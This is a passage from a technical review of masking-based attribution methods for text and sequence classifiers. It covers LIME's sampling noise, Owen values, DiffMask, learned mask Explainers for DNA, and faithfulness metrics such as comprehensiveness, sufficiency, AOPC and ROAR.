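$$SE \approx \frac{2\sigma}{\sqrt{m-n-1}}$$

With 250 tokens, 1,000 masks and $\sigma = 0.1$, this is about 0.007. Even if no token had any effect, the largest of the 250 scores would typically be about 0.02.

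Suppose a passage of 30 tokens raises the probability by 0.3, with each token contributing 0.01. These contributions are smaller than the largest chance peak. On average, only about 14 of the 30 highest scores would belong to the passage, and the other 16 to tokens with no effect. The top 30 would form about 23 runs of adjacent tokens, close to the 27 expected by chance. The map would look scattered even though all the evidence is in one place.

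If the analyst always hides or shows the 30 tokens together, the passage gets a single score of about 0.3, roughly 40 times its standard error. But the analyst has to know which tokens to group.

Using more masks also helps. With 10,000, the standard error falls to 0.002 and the largest chance peak to about 0.006, so most of the passage stands out. The extra computation can be a problem for long texts. In *Global explainability of a deep abstaining classifier*, Dhaubhadel, Mohd-Yusof and colleagues (2025) report that stable LIME results on long cancer pathology reports took a lot of computation in their earlier work, and they use a faster method based on gradients. Their classifier was a convolutional network, but LIME's sampling works the same way for a transformer.

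The simplest test for noise is to run LIME again with new masks. *When Superpixels Fail on Documents* (2026), a study of LIME on document images, measures consistency as the average rank correlation between all pairs of runs:

$$\frac{2}{R(R-1)}\sum_{a<b}\rho_s\left(\xi^{(a)}, \xi^{(b)}\right)$$

where $R$ is the number of runs, $\xi^{(a)}$ is the list of scores from run $a$, and $\rho_s$ is Spearman's correlation, which compares only the order of the scores.

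For the passage of 30 tokens, this would be about 0.14 with 1,000 masks and still only about 0.32 with 10,000, because the other 220 tokens have no effect and their order stays random. When most tokens are irrelevant, counting how many top-scoring tokens two runs share is more useful.

*Green LIME* (2025) notes that a fixed random seed makes LIME give the same result every time. This makes a map reproducible but no more accurate, since every run repeats the same chance peaks.

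Rounding can have a similar effect. Jev, a commercial model that Brom compared with Laya, returns probabilities with only two decimals. Most of its leave-one-out scores were exactly zero, so the ranking of the words with zero scores depended on how the software broke ties.

### Masking artifacts

Missingness bias can create more runs without changing how the tokens rank by score. In the example with 1,000 masks, about 19 of the 220 irrelevant tokens would score above 0.01 by chance. If hiding each token also lowered the probability by 0.01 only because the input looks strange, about 110 would. Counting runs among a fixed number of top-scoring tokens avoids this problem.

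The effect may also depend on where a mask falls. For example, hiding a full stop may disturb a classifier more than hiding an adjective. The resulting peaks would reappear in every run, so repeating LIME with new masks would not expose them, but using a different replacement for hidden tokens might.

### When the evidence itself is scattered

A scattered map can also be correct. Suppose a DNA classifier relies on the overall proportion of G and C bases. Every token then contributes a little, and the tokens with the most G and C can be anywhere in the sequence.

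Results from Berman and colleagues suggest that evidence in their DNA sequences is at least partly dispersed. Their method gives each token a mask value between 0 and 1, and 67% of the values were above 0.5. They tested the classifier with only the tokens above 0.5 visible, and then with only the others. These are the accuracies, averaged over classes:

| Visible tokens | Superkingdom | Phylum | Genus |
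| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All | 99.1% | 97.4% | 71.7% |
| Mask value above 0.5 | 76.4% | 52.6% | 40.9% |
| Mask value below 0.5 | 44.9% | 26.2% | 4.9% |
| None (guessing) | 25% | 1.8% | 0.05% |

The model identified the phylum 26% of the time from the supposedly unimportant tokens alone, far more often than by guessing. It did not come close to its full accuracy when given only the supposedly important ones. When the mask weakened the less important tokens instead of hiding them, phylum accuracy was 95.5%, so even weakened tokens seem to help.

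Some of the loss may come from the zeros that replaced hidden tokens, so Berman and colleagues also cut the sequences into pieces and classified each piece separately, without zeros. The classifier still predicted the right phylum from the "unimportant" pieces 32% of the time. This shows that these regions contain usable evidence, but not that the classifier needs them when it has the whole sequence.

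An analyst can test for dispersed evidence by shuffling the 250 tokens. If the classifier still gives the same answer, it probably relies on how often certain tokens occur and not on a long pattern in one place. A changed answer is harder to interpret, because a shuffled sequence is also an unusual input.

Planting evidence in the training data tests the masking method more directly. An analyst could train one classifier on sequences in which a compact block of ten invented tokens determines the label, and another on sequences in which the same ten tokens are spread out. A good method should give a compact map for the first classifier and a scattered map for the second. If both maps are scattered, the method is causing the scatter in the first.

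This works only if the classifier uses the planted tokens as intended. Brom added five invented words to Laya's training data. One determined a label alone, two were interchangeable, and two others determined a label only as a pair. Laya learned to give the right labels with at least about 97% accuracy. But each word of the last pair changed the log-odds by a median of 2.4 on its own, even though neither determined a label alone in the training data. The analyst should therefore test the planted tokens separately and together before using them to judge a map.

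For example, the classifier may learn to recognize just two of the ten tokens in the planted block, since those two are always enough. A map with two separate peaks would then be correct, even though the analyst planted one compact block.

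## Can learned or grouped masks give focused attributions?

Hiding whole phrases or sentences at once is the simplest way to get a less scattered map, but the analyst has to choose the groups. The evidence in a review may fill half a sentence or run across two, and a DNA sequence has no punctuation to guide the choice.

### A tree of neighbouring tokens

The partition explainer in the SHAP library gets around this by using groups of many sizes. It arranges the tokens in a tree, in which neighbouring tokens form small groups and neighbouring groups form larger ones, and computes Owen values from the top down. Owen values are a variant of Shapley values for players who belong to teams. *Levels Structures for Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (Fulop, 2024) points out that the correct name for values computed on a tree with several levels is Winter values, but the SHAP documentation calls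 them Owen values.

Rashid, Amparore and colleagues (2026), in *ShapBPT*, a method for images, give a compact formula for trees that always split in two:

$$\Omega_i(Q,T) = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\Omega_i(Q\cup T_2,\,T_1) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\Omega_i(Q,\,T_1)$$

Here $T$ is a group that splits into $T_1$, which contains token $i$, and $T_2$. $Q$ is the set of visible tokens outside $T$. At every level, the formula averages two cases, one with the neighbouring group $T_2$ visible and one with it hidden. For a group that is not split, the formula divides the effect of revealing the whole group equally among its tokens.

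Suppose a classifier flags urgent refund requests. For the message "Send refund now, urgently", it gives a probability of 0.90 if "refund" and at least one of "now" and "urgently" are visible, and 0.10 otherwise. The scores have to add up to 0.80:

| Method | Send | refund | now | urgently |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Shapley values | 0 | 0.53 | 0.13 | 0.13 |
| Owen values, tree (Send refund) (now urgently) | 0 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
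| Owen values, tree (Send (refund now)) (urgently) | 0 | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0 |

With the first tree, neither half of the message triggers a flag without the other, so each half gets 0.40. With the second, the group containing "refund" and "now" is enough for a flag, so "urgently" gets zero, even though the classifier treats "now" and "urgently" identically. An analyst who finds a surprising zero should therefore try another tree.

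According to the SHAP documentation, a group's total does not depend on how the software subdivides the group. This lets the analyst report the score of 0.40 for the phrase "now, urgently" in the first tree without splitting it between the words.

This method also needs far fewer model runs than computing exact Shapley values. According to Rashid and colleagues, the number of runs grows as $4^d$ for a balanced tree with $d$ levels. A tree over 256 tokens has eight levels, so it needs roughly 65,000 runs instead of $2^{256}$. That is still a lot, so in practice the software limits the number of runs. It repeatedly splits the group with the highest total and leaves the others whole.

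This shortcut can make a map look smoother than the evidence warrants. If one decisive word is worth 0.32 and the software doesn't split its group of 32 words, every word in the group gets 0.01. The software may also never split a group in which a strongly positive word and a strongly negative one cancel out, because the group's total is near zero.

Shu, Fannin and colleagues (2026), in *Using clinical notes to identify children with speech-language delay*, used the partition explainer on a version of BERT pretrained on medical text. They fine-tuned the model on notes from 1,733 matched pairs of children with and without a diagnosed delay. On new visits, the model flagged 725 notes, of which only 52% had a matching diagnostic code. The researchers wanted to treat the other 48% as cases that doctors had noticed but not coded, so they needed to know what the model's predictions were based on.

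Shu and colleagues scored whole phrases, using the groups in the tree. The highest-scoring phrases were "expressive speech delay", "speech delay" and "expressive speech", and all of the top 20 raised the probability of a delay. They conclude that the classifier's decisions are based on clinically relevant reasoning. The phrases are plausible, and they are easier to judge than word fragments.

The ranking still depends partly on the trees. Within one occurrence of "expressive speech delay", a tree can group "expressive speech" or "speech delay", but not both, because they overlap. Either some notes contain the shorter phrases on their own, or the software divided the same phrase differently in different notes.

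A tree that merges neighbouring pieces of text also cannot group two distant passages without including everything between them. For such cases, *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (Sun, 2026) describes explanations that score pairs of tokens or passages, such as a name in a claim and the same name in the evidence for it.

### DiffMask and the hindsight bias

Researchers can train a network to choose which tokens to hide, rather than group tokens in advance. *How do Decisions Emerge across Layers in Neural Models?* (De Cao, Schlichtkrull and colleagues, 2020) introduced DiffMask, an early method of this kind for transformers, to correct a fault in searches for the smallest set of tokens that preserves a prediction.

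De Cao and colleagues illustrate the fault with a network that decides whether a row of digits contains more 8s than 1s. The search always ends with a single 8, because "8" on its own also contains more 8s than 1s. But the network was right more than 99% of the time, so it must have counted all the 8s and 1s. They use the term "hindsight bias" to mean that a token may turn out to be unnecessary even though the network used it.

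The same thing happened with BERT on a question about where the Broncos practised for the Super Bowl. The search kept only the answer and discarded everything else, including the question. The resulting attribution is as focused as possible, but it poorly explains how BERT found the answer.

DiffMask works in four steps:

1. It runs the model on the full text and stores the vectors from each layer.
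2. For each layer up to a chosen depth, a small network uses these vectors to vote on whether to keep or hide each token. One vote to hide a token is enough.
3. It replaces the embeddings of the hidden tokens with a learned vector $b$ and runs the model again.
4. It compares the two outputs and adjusts the small networks and $b$, while the model's own weights stay fixed.

The embedding of token $i$ in the second run is

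$$\hat{x}_i = z_i x_i + (1-z_i)\,b, \qquad z_i = \prod_{k=0}^{\ell} v_i^{(k)}$$

where $v_i^{(k)}$ is the vote from layer $k$ and $z_i$ is the resulting gate. Training minimizes the number of gates that are not zero, on condition that the new output stays within a set distance of the original.

The number of open gates changes in jumps, so it provides no gradient for training. DiffMask therefore draws each gate's value at random from a distribution that often gives exactly 0 but also allows values between 0 and 1. A token's final score is the probability that its gate is not zero. De Cao and colleagues consider even a small positive value "a leak of information".

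To prevent the hindsight bias, the votes can use only what the model has computed up to that layer, and the same small networks have to work for all texts. When De Cao and colleagues fitted the gates to a single text instead, the bias returned.

In the digit task, DiffMask kept every digit at first because the model did not yet have information about which ones to count. After the layer that combined the digits with the question, it kept all the 8s and 1s and dropped the rest. This is the only experiment with a known right answer, and its model was a small recurrent network, not a transformer.

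In a BERT sentiment classifier, DiffMask hid 46% of the tokens without lowering the F1 score. It could drop articles, punctuation and pronouns, but tended to keep adjectives and nouns. For the Broncos question, it kept the words of the question, "practice" in both sentences of the passage, and every name that could have been the answer. This map is more scattered than the one from the search, and probably more faithful.

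### A second network that produces the mask

DiffMask isn't designed to favour selecting neighbouring tokens together, but Berman and colleagues built this into their method for DNA. They adapted it from a method for photographs in *What You See is What You Classify* (Stalder, Perraudin and colleagues, 2022). Both methods train a second network, the Explainer, to produce masks for a classifier whose weights stay fixed.

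In the DNA version, the Explainer is a small recurrent network that reads the sequence in both directions. For every class, it gives each token a value between 0 and 1. The program multiplies the token's embedding by the value from the correct class's mask, and does so again just before mean pooling. Training minimizes the sum of four terms, all with the same weight:

$$L = L_c + L_e + L_a + L_{tv}$$

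| Term | What makes it small |
| --- | --- |
| Classification, $L_c$ | The classifier gives the correct label to the masked sequence |
| Entropy of the complement, $L_e$ | The classifier is unsure when the mask is inverted, so that a value of 0.9 becomes 0.1 |
| Area, $L_a$ | The average mask value is low, and the visible share stays between a set minimum and maximum |
| Total variation, $L_{tv}$ | Neighbouring tokens have similar mask values |

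The entropy term encourages the Explainer to hide nothing, although Berman and colleagues describe it as an incentive to hide everything. If the mask is 1 everywhere, its complement is blank, so the classifier should be as unsure as possible. Stalder and colleagues note that such a mask would satisfy the first two terms. Only the area term encourages the Explainer to hide anything, which may help explain why the masks hide so little.

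The classification term uses the correct label rather than the predicted one. Stalder and colleagues considered both options and assumed a classifier that is nearly always right on its training data. The DNA classifier is only about 72% accurate on test data for genera. When it is wrong, the mask shows which tokens would best support the correct label, so it does not explain the mistake.

These are the accuracies on the test sequences, averaged over classes:

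| Input to the classifier | Superkingdom | Genus |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Whole sequence | 99.05% | 71.67% |
| Graded mask | 98.39% | 69.88% |
| Mask rounded to 0 or 1 | 76.42% | 40.86% |
| Inverted graded mask | 46.70% | 5.71% |
| Inverted rounded mask | 44.85% | 4.92% |
| None (guessing) | 25% | 0.05% |

Graded masks lower accuracy by less than one percentage point for superkingdoms and less than two for genera. Rounding the same masks lowers it by another 22 points for superkingdoms and 29 for genera, so the classifier must have been using something that rounding removed. The small drop with graded masks therefore doesn't show that they hid only irrelevant tokens.

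### Why graded masks leak

Rounding raises every value above 0.5 to 1 and lowers the rest to 0. Strengthening the visible tokens should do little harm, so the drop in accuracy probably comes mainly from removing tokens that had only been weakened. The zeros may also disturb the classifier, but accuracy for superkingdoms was even lower, at 69.98%, when it received the visible pieces without zeros. Short pieces are unusual inputs too, however.

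The tokens that look hidden in a rounded map kept at least a sixth of their strength on average. The published mean mask value was 0.73, and 67.28% of the values were above 0.5. Even if all of those had been exactly 1, the rest would have had to average about 0.17 to produce that mean.

A token embedding scaled to a sixth of its strength can keep much more than a sixth of its information. Many transformers normalize a vector before using it, by subtracting its mean and dividing by its standard deviation. The vector (3, −1, −2) and the same vector scaled to 20%, (0.6, −0.2, −0.4), both become about (1.39, −0.46, −0.93). If the model normalizes the embeddings before attention and adds nothing to them first, the first attention step receives the same input for a token at 20% as for one at 100%, and only a value of exactly 0 removes the token.

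The area term encourages such leaks because a token with a mask value of 0.17 adds only 17% as much to the penalty as a fully kept token, however much information the classifier can still get from it. Leaks were probably less of a problem for photographs, where Stalder and colleagues describe their masks as effectively binary. The DNA masks had many values close to 1, but the lower values were spread out and did not quite reach zero.

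One remedy is to use hard masks during training, as DiffMask does whenever it draws a zero. But hard masks can be difficult to train. *Metonymy in vision models undermines attention-based interpretability* (2026) reports that purely hard masks gave no training signal for hidden parts of an image, so the visible region could shrink but not grow. In pictures of lungs, both soft and hard masks often covered only the left lung. The paper's solution is to compute the output with a hard mask and the weight updates with a graded one.

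Noise offers another remedy. Ellinson, Afshar and Cripps (2026), in *Hide&Seek*, mix each feature with a random value $\hat{x}_j$ of the same feature from the data:

$$z_j = m_j x_j + (1-m_j)\,\hat{x}_j$$

If $m_j$ is 0.2, the original value accounts for only about 6% of the variation in $z_j$, whereas with plain scaling a network could recover it exactly by multiplying by 5. Ellinson and colleagues tested this method with simple networks on tables of numbers, small images and gene measurements, so its effect on a transformer's embeddings is still unknown.

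Their main concern was a different leak, which arises when the network that selects features and the one that predicts the label are trained together. *Have We Learned to Explain?* (Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues, 2021) demonstrated it with a system that identified handwritten digits with 96% accuracy from a single visible pixel. The selecting network had recognized the digit and encoded it in the pixel's position.

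Berman and colleagues' classifier cannot learn such a code because its weights are fixed, but the Explainer could still learn mask patterns that push the classifier towards a label. The paper also does not specify whether each test mask was for the true class or a predicted class. If it was for the true class, the mask itself may contain information about the answer, which would make the 98.39% too favorable.

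### Did the Explainer find the focus or create it?

The classifier does much better with the tokens the Explainer marked as important than with the rest, so the Explainer did find some differences between tokens. But it marked about twice as many tokens as it left unmarked, and the paper has no comparison with random blocks of the same size.

The rest of the input also contains usable evidence. Accuracy with inverted masks was 46.70%, and rounding these masks hardly changed it, so leakage from the important tokens explains little of this accuracy.

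The masks also tended to have higher values at certain positions, which Berman and colleagues attribute to how they prepared the data. Applying each mask to a different sequence would be an easy control. If accuracy stayed about the same, the masks would mostly reflect position rather than the content of each sequence.

On average, a rounded mask shows about 168 of the 250 tokens, in 3.35 blocks of about 51 tokens each. The same number of tokens placed at random would form about 56 blocks. The masks are therefore much smoother than chance, but they are not very focused, since they highlight two-thirds of the input.

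The loss shows how much of this smoothness comes from the method. In a sequence of 250 tokens, showing one more token adds 1/250, or 0.004, to the area term. Each switch between hidden and visible adds another 0.004 to the total variation. For masks of zeros and ones within the allowed size, this has two consequences:

- An isolated visible token costs 0.012, while a token at the edge of an existing block costs 0.004.
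- Filling a gap of one token between two visible ones costs 0.004 but saves 0.008, so it pays even if the token is irrelevant.

Suppose that hiding a token lowers the probability of the correct label from 0.98 to 0.97, which raises the classification term by about 0.010. Leaving the entropy term aside, the token is worth showing if it is next to a block of shown tokens, but not if it stands alone. Two tokens with the same effect on the classifier can therefore differ in whether they are shown, because of their neighbours. Stalder and colleagues say that the term responsible for this is meant to make attributions "appear visually coherent".

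An analyst could measure the influence of the total variation loss by training several Explainers with different weights on it, including zero. If the same regions stood out each time, the classifier would probably depend on them. If the blocks broke up into single tokens while the accuracy with rounded masks stayed the same or rose, the total variation loss would have created the focus.

Berman and colleagues compare their masks with LIME on only one sequence, and they judge the maps by how easy they are to read. They do not test whether hiding LIME's highest-scoring tokens affects the classifier more than hiding their own method's. The comparison also favors their method because LIME has no term that rewards smoothness.

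In *LLM Explainability via Attributive Masking Learning*, Barkan, Toib and colleagues (2024) compared methods for text more widely. Their objective for learning masks also has terms for the masked text, its complement and the amount shown, but none for smoothness. They measured how far a label's probability fell after removing the highest-scoring tokens. For RoBERTa on long film reviews, it fell by 0.52 with learned masks and 0.04 with LIME. On short film reviews, LIME did better, with a fall of 0.36 compared with 0.24 for learned masks.

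Further training on each text raised the learned masks' results to 0.79 and 0.58. However, Barkan and colleagues tuned the method for each measure and kept the map that scored best on it, so part of these gains comes from optimising for the measures themselves. The results still show that a learned mask can beat LIME on long texts without a preference for neighbouring tokens, though not that Berman and colleagues' masks would.

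The clearest advantage of the DNA method is speed. Training the Explainer took 15 hours and 40 minutes, and it then produced masks for all 103,638 test sequences in 20 minutes, or about 0.012 seconds each. LIME takes 26 seconds per sequence, so the Explainer saves time once an analyst has more than about 2,200 sequences to explain. However, every new classifier needs a new Explainer, and Sarpong and Commey point out that researchers have to validate this model too.

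Three blocks are also easier to read than dozens of separate tokens, especially for a biologist who wants to compare them with known genes. An analyst could use the masks for a quick first pass over a large collection. For the sequences that matter, the analyst could then hide the blocks completely, one at a time and together, and see how the classifier's output changes.

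## How can a masking explanation be checked?

If an attribution has found the words that a prediction depends on, hiding them should change the prediction, and keeping only them should preserve it. DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, turned these expectations into two standard measures. Comprehensiveness is the drop in probability when the top-scoring tokens are hidden, and sufficiency is the drop when only those tokens stay visible:

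$$\text{comp} = f(x) - f(x_{-R}), \qquad \text{suff} = f(x) - f(x_{R})$$

Here $R$ is the set of top tokens, $x_{-R}$ is the text without them, $x_R$ is the text with only them, and $f$ is the probability of the label that the model predicted for the full text. A good attribution has high comprehensiveness and, counterintuitively, low sufficiency.

In "Anna loved this wonderful film", an attribution that marks only "loved" scores very well on sufficiency (0.01, where lower is better) and very poorly on comprehensiveness (0.01, where higher is better). Both scores are correct, because either "loved" or "wonderful" is enough for the label on its own. Low comprehensiveness can also mean that the model has already learned the answer, as with Trinh and colleagues' fine-tuned copies.

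The results depend on how many tokens count as "top", so researchers often average over several numbers. One version, the area over the perturbation curve (AOPC), hides the top token, then the top two, and so on up to $L$:

$$\text{AOPC} = \frac{1}{L+1}\sum_{k=1}^{L}\left[f(x) - f(x_{-R_k})\right]$$

where $R_k$ contains the $k$ highest-scoring tokens. For averaged sufficiency, $f(x_{R_k})$ replaces $f(x_{-R_k})$. With "loved" first and "wonderful" second, the drops are 0.01 and 0.43, and the averaged comprehensiveness is 0.15.

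The two measures can rank attributions in opposite orders, as Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, prove. Suppose a classifier flags the message "Refund now or cancel today" with a probability of 0.90 if it can see "refund" and "now" or "cancel" and "today", and 0.10 otherwise:

| Marked words | Comprehensiveness (high is good) | Sufficiency (low is good) |
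| --- | --- | --- |
| refund, now | 0 | 0 |
| refund, cancel | 0.80 | 0.80 |

The first pair is better for someone who wants an example of what triggers a flag, and the second is better for someone who wants to know which words to remove. Shanklin and colleagues argue that the choice of measure needs to be justified by the setting in this way.

Papers also report scores under different conventions. Some reverse the sign of sufficiency so that higher is better, and *Explanation Bias is a Product* (2025) swaps the two definitions in its prose, although its formulas are the usual ones.

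In *Learning from Sufficient Rationales*, Kamp, Beinborn and Fokkens (2025) computed sufficiency for words that people had marked as evidence, using four small transformers and six datasets. They expected models to do best when the marked words were nearly sufficient. But the models were generally right more often on the 10% of examples with the highest values, where the marked words were least sufficient, than on the 10% with the lowest. Kamp and colleagues conclude that sufficiency measures the impact of the surrounding words, and they rename it "contextual impact".

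Part of their result follows from the formula, because they tracked the probability of the correct label. That probability can fall by 0.6 only if it was at least 0.6 on the full text, so the model must have been right. DeYoung and colleagues avoid this by tracking the probability of the predicted label.

### Measuring against the fully masked input

Suppose a classifier gives a review a 0.98 probability of being positive, 0.92 when only the top tokens are visible, and 0.90 when every token is masked. The whole text raises the probability by 0.08, and the top tokens alone raise it by 0.02, a quarter as much, even though the sufficiency of 0.06 looks good.

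Carton, Rathore and Tan (2020), in *Evaluating and Characterizing Human Rationales*, therefore divide by the difference between the full and the empty input. Apart from cutting off values outside the range from 0 to 1, their formulas amount to

$$\text{NormSuff} = \frac{f(x_R) - f(x_\varnothing)}{f(x) - f(x_\varnothing)}, \qquad \text{NormComp} = \frac{f(x) - f(x_{-R})}{f(x) - f(x_\varnothing)}$$

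After normalization, higher is better for both sufficiency and comprehensiveness. In the example, normalized sufficiency is 0.25. If hiding the top tokens lowers the probability to 0.91, raw comprehensiveness is only 0.07, but normalized comprehensiveness is 0.88.

Carton and colleagues found this problem in a classifier for personal attacks in Wikipedia comments. Their annotators had marked only attacks, so harmless comments had few marked words or none. These selections still looked sufficient, because the classifier also predicted "no attack" for an empty text. After normalization, they were barely more informative than an empty text.

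Normalized values become unstable when the full and baseline predictions are close. If the predictions are 0.98 and 0.97, a change of 0.005 in the output moves the normalized value by half the scale. The values also depend on what counts as an empty input. Carton and colleagues delete every word, while *Flexible Instance-Specific Rationalization of NLP Models* (2021) uses a sequence of zeros. Reporting the raw probabilities as well is therefore safest.

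### Are the top tokens better than random ones?

Hiding a fifth of a text may lower the probability whichever words are missing. Basu and Chakraborty (2026), in *ICE*, compare the top tokens with $M$ random sets of the same size, using normalized sufficiency. The p-value is

$$p = \frac{1 + \#\{\text{random sets that do at least as well}\}}{M+1}$$

They tested seven language models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters on four English tasks, using two attribution methods based on attention weights and gradients. For each text, they compared the top 20% of tokens with 50 random sets. When they deleted the other tokens, the top tokens beat random ones less than half the time in 18 of 56 combinations of model, task and method. In 16 of these 18, the top tokens still won at least 40% of the comparisons, so most of these attributions were about as uninformative as a random choice.

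Changing how hidden tokens were replaced sometimes reversed the result. On a task that compares two sentences, the attention scores of Llama 3.2 beat 86.4% of random sets when the hidden tokens were deleted, but only 42.6% when words from other texts replaced them. For Qwen 2.5 on the same task, the two figures were 77.3% and 77.5%. Basu and Chakraborty recommend using at least two replacement methods and treating any difference between the results as uncertainty.

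A related experiment on the written reasoning of larger models shows that raw scores can mislead. Removing the supposedly important reasoning steps of a 70-billion-parameter Llama model gave a comprehensiveness of 0.95 on one set of questions, but only 19% of the random selections scored lower.

Very short texts limit this test. A five-word review contains only ten pairs of words, so a random draw will pick even the best pair about one time in ten.

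### Similar classifiers with different scores

*Robust Infidelity* (Crothers, Viktor and Japkowicz, 2023) tests whether a classifier with a higher fidelity score can be called more interpretable, using BERT and RoBERTa classifiers for four tasks. The tokens that the explanation scored highest were replaced with the unknown-word token, one after another, until the label changed. The fidelity score is 1 minus the average share of tokens masked.

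For toxic comments on Wikipedia, the two classifiers were almost equally good, with F1 scores of 90.3 for BERT and 90.7 for RoBERTa. The fidelity scores were 30.4% for BERT and 11.8% for RoBERTa. RoBERTa's label never changed on 86% of the comments, compared with 9% for BERT.

These figures imply that when RoBERTa's label did change, the change required masking about 16% of the tokens on average, compared with 67% for BERT. About 91% of the comments in the dataset are harmless. If the tested sample had a similar mix, BERT must have labelled most harmless comments toxic once enough words were masked. In that case, its higher score reflects a strange reaction to masked text. RoBERTa's behavior is more sensible, since removing words from a harmless comment rarely makes it toxic.

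Crothers and colleagues propose the name "sensitivity to iterative masking" for what such scores measure. They still consider the scores useful for comparing attributions of the same model, but not for comparing different models.

Two models can get different scores even if neither reacts strangely to masks. Suppose a second film classifier uses only "loved", and its probability falls from 0.98 to 0.55 without that word. A perfect ranking then has an average comprehensiveness of 0.29 over two steps, compared with 0.15 for the classifier that accepts either word. *Normalized AOPC* (2024) corrects for this by rescaling each score between the lowest and highest values possible for that model, which takes a lot of computation.

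Ranjbar-Noiey and Parde (2026), in *Behind the [MASK]*, ran deletion and insertion tests on classifiers that detect dementia from transcripts of speech. One was an ordinary BERT classifier, and the other, DAPF, predicts a diagnosis word at a mask token in a prompt. They ranked tokens by how much each supposedly supported "dementia", using Integrated Gradients. Deletion masks the top tokens, and insertion restores them in a masked transcript. The results, in percentage points, are averages over 48 transcripts and five training runs. A positive number means that the probability of dementia moved in the expected direction:

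| Classifier and test | Top 5% | Top 20% | Top 50% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DAPF, deletion | 0.8 | 0.6 | −3.2 |
| DAPF, insertion | −1.9 | −3.5 | −9.2 |
| BERT, deletion | 2.6 | 1.4 | 0.7 |
| BERT, insertion | 3.7 | 8.1 | 12.2 |

DAPF was slightly more accurate, at 83% compared with 81%, but restoring the words marked as evidence for dementia lowered its predicted probability of dementia. Ranjbar-Noiey and Parde conclude that its attributions are less faithful. Alternatively, DAPF may give heavily masked transcripts a high probability of dementia, so that restoring almost any words would lower it. Restoring random words would help to distinguish these explanations.

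### Judging masking methods by masking

A leave-one-out score always gets the best result on a comprehensiveness test that hides one token, provided the test uses the same replacement as the score. The token with the highest score is, by definition, the one whose removal lowers the probability most. The test therefore can't show whether the mask itself caused the drop.

Sarpong and Commey point out that some researchers check whether the scores add up to the difference between the full and baseline predictions. Shapley values pass this test automatically.

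Testing many masks doesn't remove the problem, because someone has to choose them. Shanklin and colleagues describe a measure called infidelity, which compares the sum of the hidden tokens' scores with the actual drop. For masking, it is

$$\text{infidelity} = \mathbb{E}_{H}\left[\left(\sum_{i\in H} a_i - \left[f(x) - f(x_{-H})\right]\right)^2\right]$$

where $H$ is a randomly chosen set of hidden tokens and $a_i$ is a token's score. Lower is better. For "Anna loved this wonderful film", leave-one-out scores have an infidelity of zero if the test hides only single words. If it hides "loved", "wonderful" or both, equally often, their infidelity is 0.056, and Shapley values do better with 0.028. Each choice of masks favors the method that was built for similar masks.

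*When Explainability Meets Privacy* (2025) also uses soft versions of the measures, which weaken tokens according to their scores. With these versions, a method that gives every token a high score removes far more information than one that gives high scores to only a few. *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (2026) corrects for the expected loss of information.

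Four other checks depend less on how the original classifier reacts to masks:

| Check | What it assumes | Main cost |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Retraining | A new model will need the evidence that the old one used | Dozens of training runs |
| Fluent rewriting | The label changes most easily where the prediction's evidence was | An editing model for each task |
| Randomized weights | Faithful scores change when the model's learned behavior is destroyed | Scoring the texts again |
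| Planted evidence | The model uses the planted words as intended, and real evidence is similar | A training run for each planted pattern, plus tests |

### Retraining without the top tokens

*A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (2018) introduced the retraining test that Pham and colleagues applied to film reviews. The test was designed for image classifiers and is called ROAR, short for "remove and retrain". The retrained model has been trained on incomplete inputs, so they are no longer outside its training distribution.

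ROAR can make a good attribution look bad when the input is redundant. In "The movie is great. I really liked it.", a classifier may use only "great". If ROAR masks that word, the retrained model can learn from "liked" instead and be just as accurate.

Madsen, Meade and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating the Faithfulness of Importance Measures in NLP*, solve this with Recursive ROAR. They mask the top 10% of tokens, retrain, compute new scores with the new model and mask another 10%. If the scores are faithful, "liked" should be masked in the second round. They summarize the result as

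$$\text{RACU} = \frac{\int_0^1 \left[b(r) - p(r)\right]dr}{\int_0^1 \left[b(r) - b(1)\right]dr}$$

where $p(r)$ is the performance after masking a share $r$ of the tokens by score, and $b(r)$ is the performance after masking the same share at random. Random scores get about 0%.

On health records with a lot of repetition, plain ROAR gave no evidence that any of three gradient-based methods was faithful for RoBERTa, but the recursive version gave evidence that all three were. The best method varied by task. Integrated Gradients scored 35% on long film reviews, ahead of the other two methods, but −28% on questions that require three facts from a text.

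Negative values can arise when masking leaks the label. Madsen and colleagues compute scores for the correct label, so masking may remove "bad" from negative reviews but leave it in positive ones. A model retrained on the masked reviews can then learn to treat "bad" as a sign of a positive review. *How to Explain your Unexplainable Video Anomaly Detector* (2026) describes a related finding that the shape of a mask can reveal the class. That finding comes from ROAD, a test that doesn't retrain the model.

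With nine masking levels and five repetitions, testing one method takes 45 training runs, and random masking takes another 45. Recursive ROAR also requires scoring the training texts again at every level. For the 17,212 film reviews in the training set, which average 181 tokens, each round of scoring with leave-one-out would take about 3 million classifier runs.

A more basic limitation is that the retrained models are not the model the analyst wants to explain. Madsen and colleagues acknowledge that their test evaluates a type of model on a task, not a particular trained model. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) also found that ROAR and ROAD have a "blurriness bias", so these tests need particular care when used on smooth maps, such as those of Berman and colleagues.

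### Fluent rewriting

In *Counterfactuals As a Means for Evaluating Faithfulness of Attribution Methods*, Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh (2024) test an attribution method by replacing the tokens it ranks highest with words that make the text fit a different label. They first train an editor, a language model that fills in gaps to match a given label. They then mask the top 10% of tokens and use the editor to fill them in. If the predicted label doesn't change, they try 20%, and so on up to 50%. A better attribution method should need fewer changes.

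They tested two versions of Gemma-2b, a 2-billion-parameter language model, on 200 examples per dataset. For short film reviews, these were the average shares of tokens masked with one of the editors:

| Attribution method | Fine-tuned model | General-purpose model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gradient size | 33.5% | 41.4% |
| Leave-one-out | 35.5% | 40.8% |
| KernelSHAP | 44.1% | 43.6% |
| Integrated Gradients | 45.7% | 44.7% |
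| Random | 44.6% | 44.8% |

Integrated Gradients did no better than chance, but Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh ran it with only 5 steps, while Madsen and colleagues used 50. On news topics, no method consistently beat random selection for the general-purpose model.

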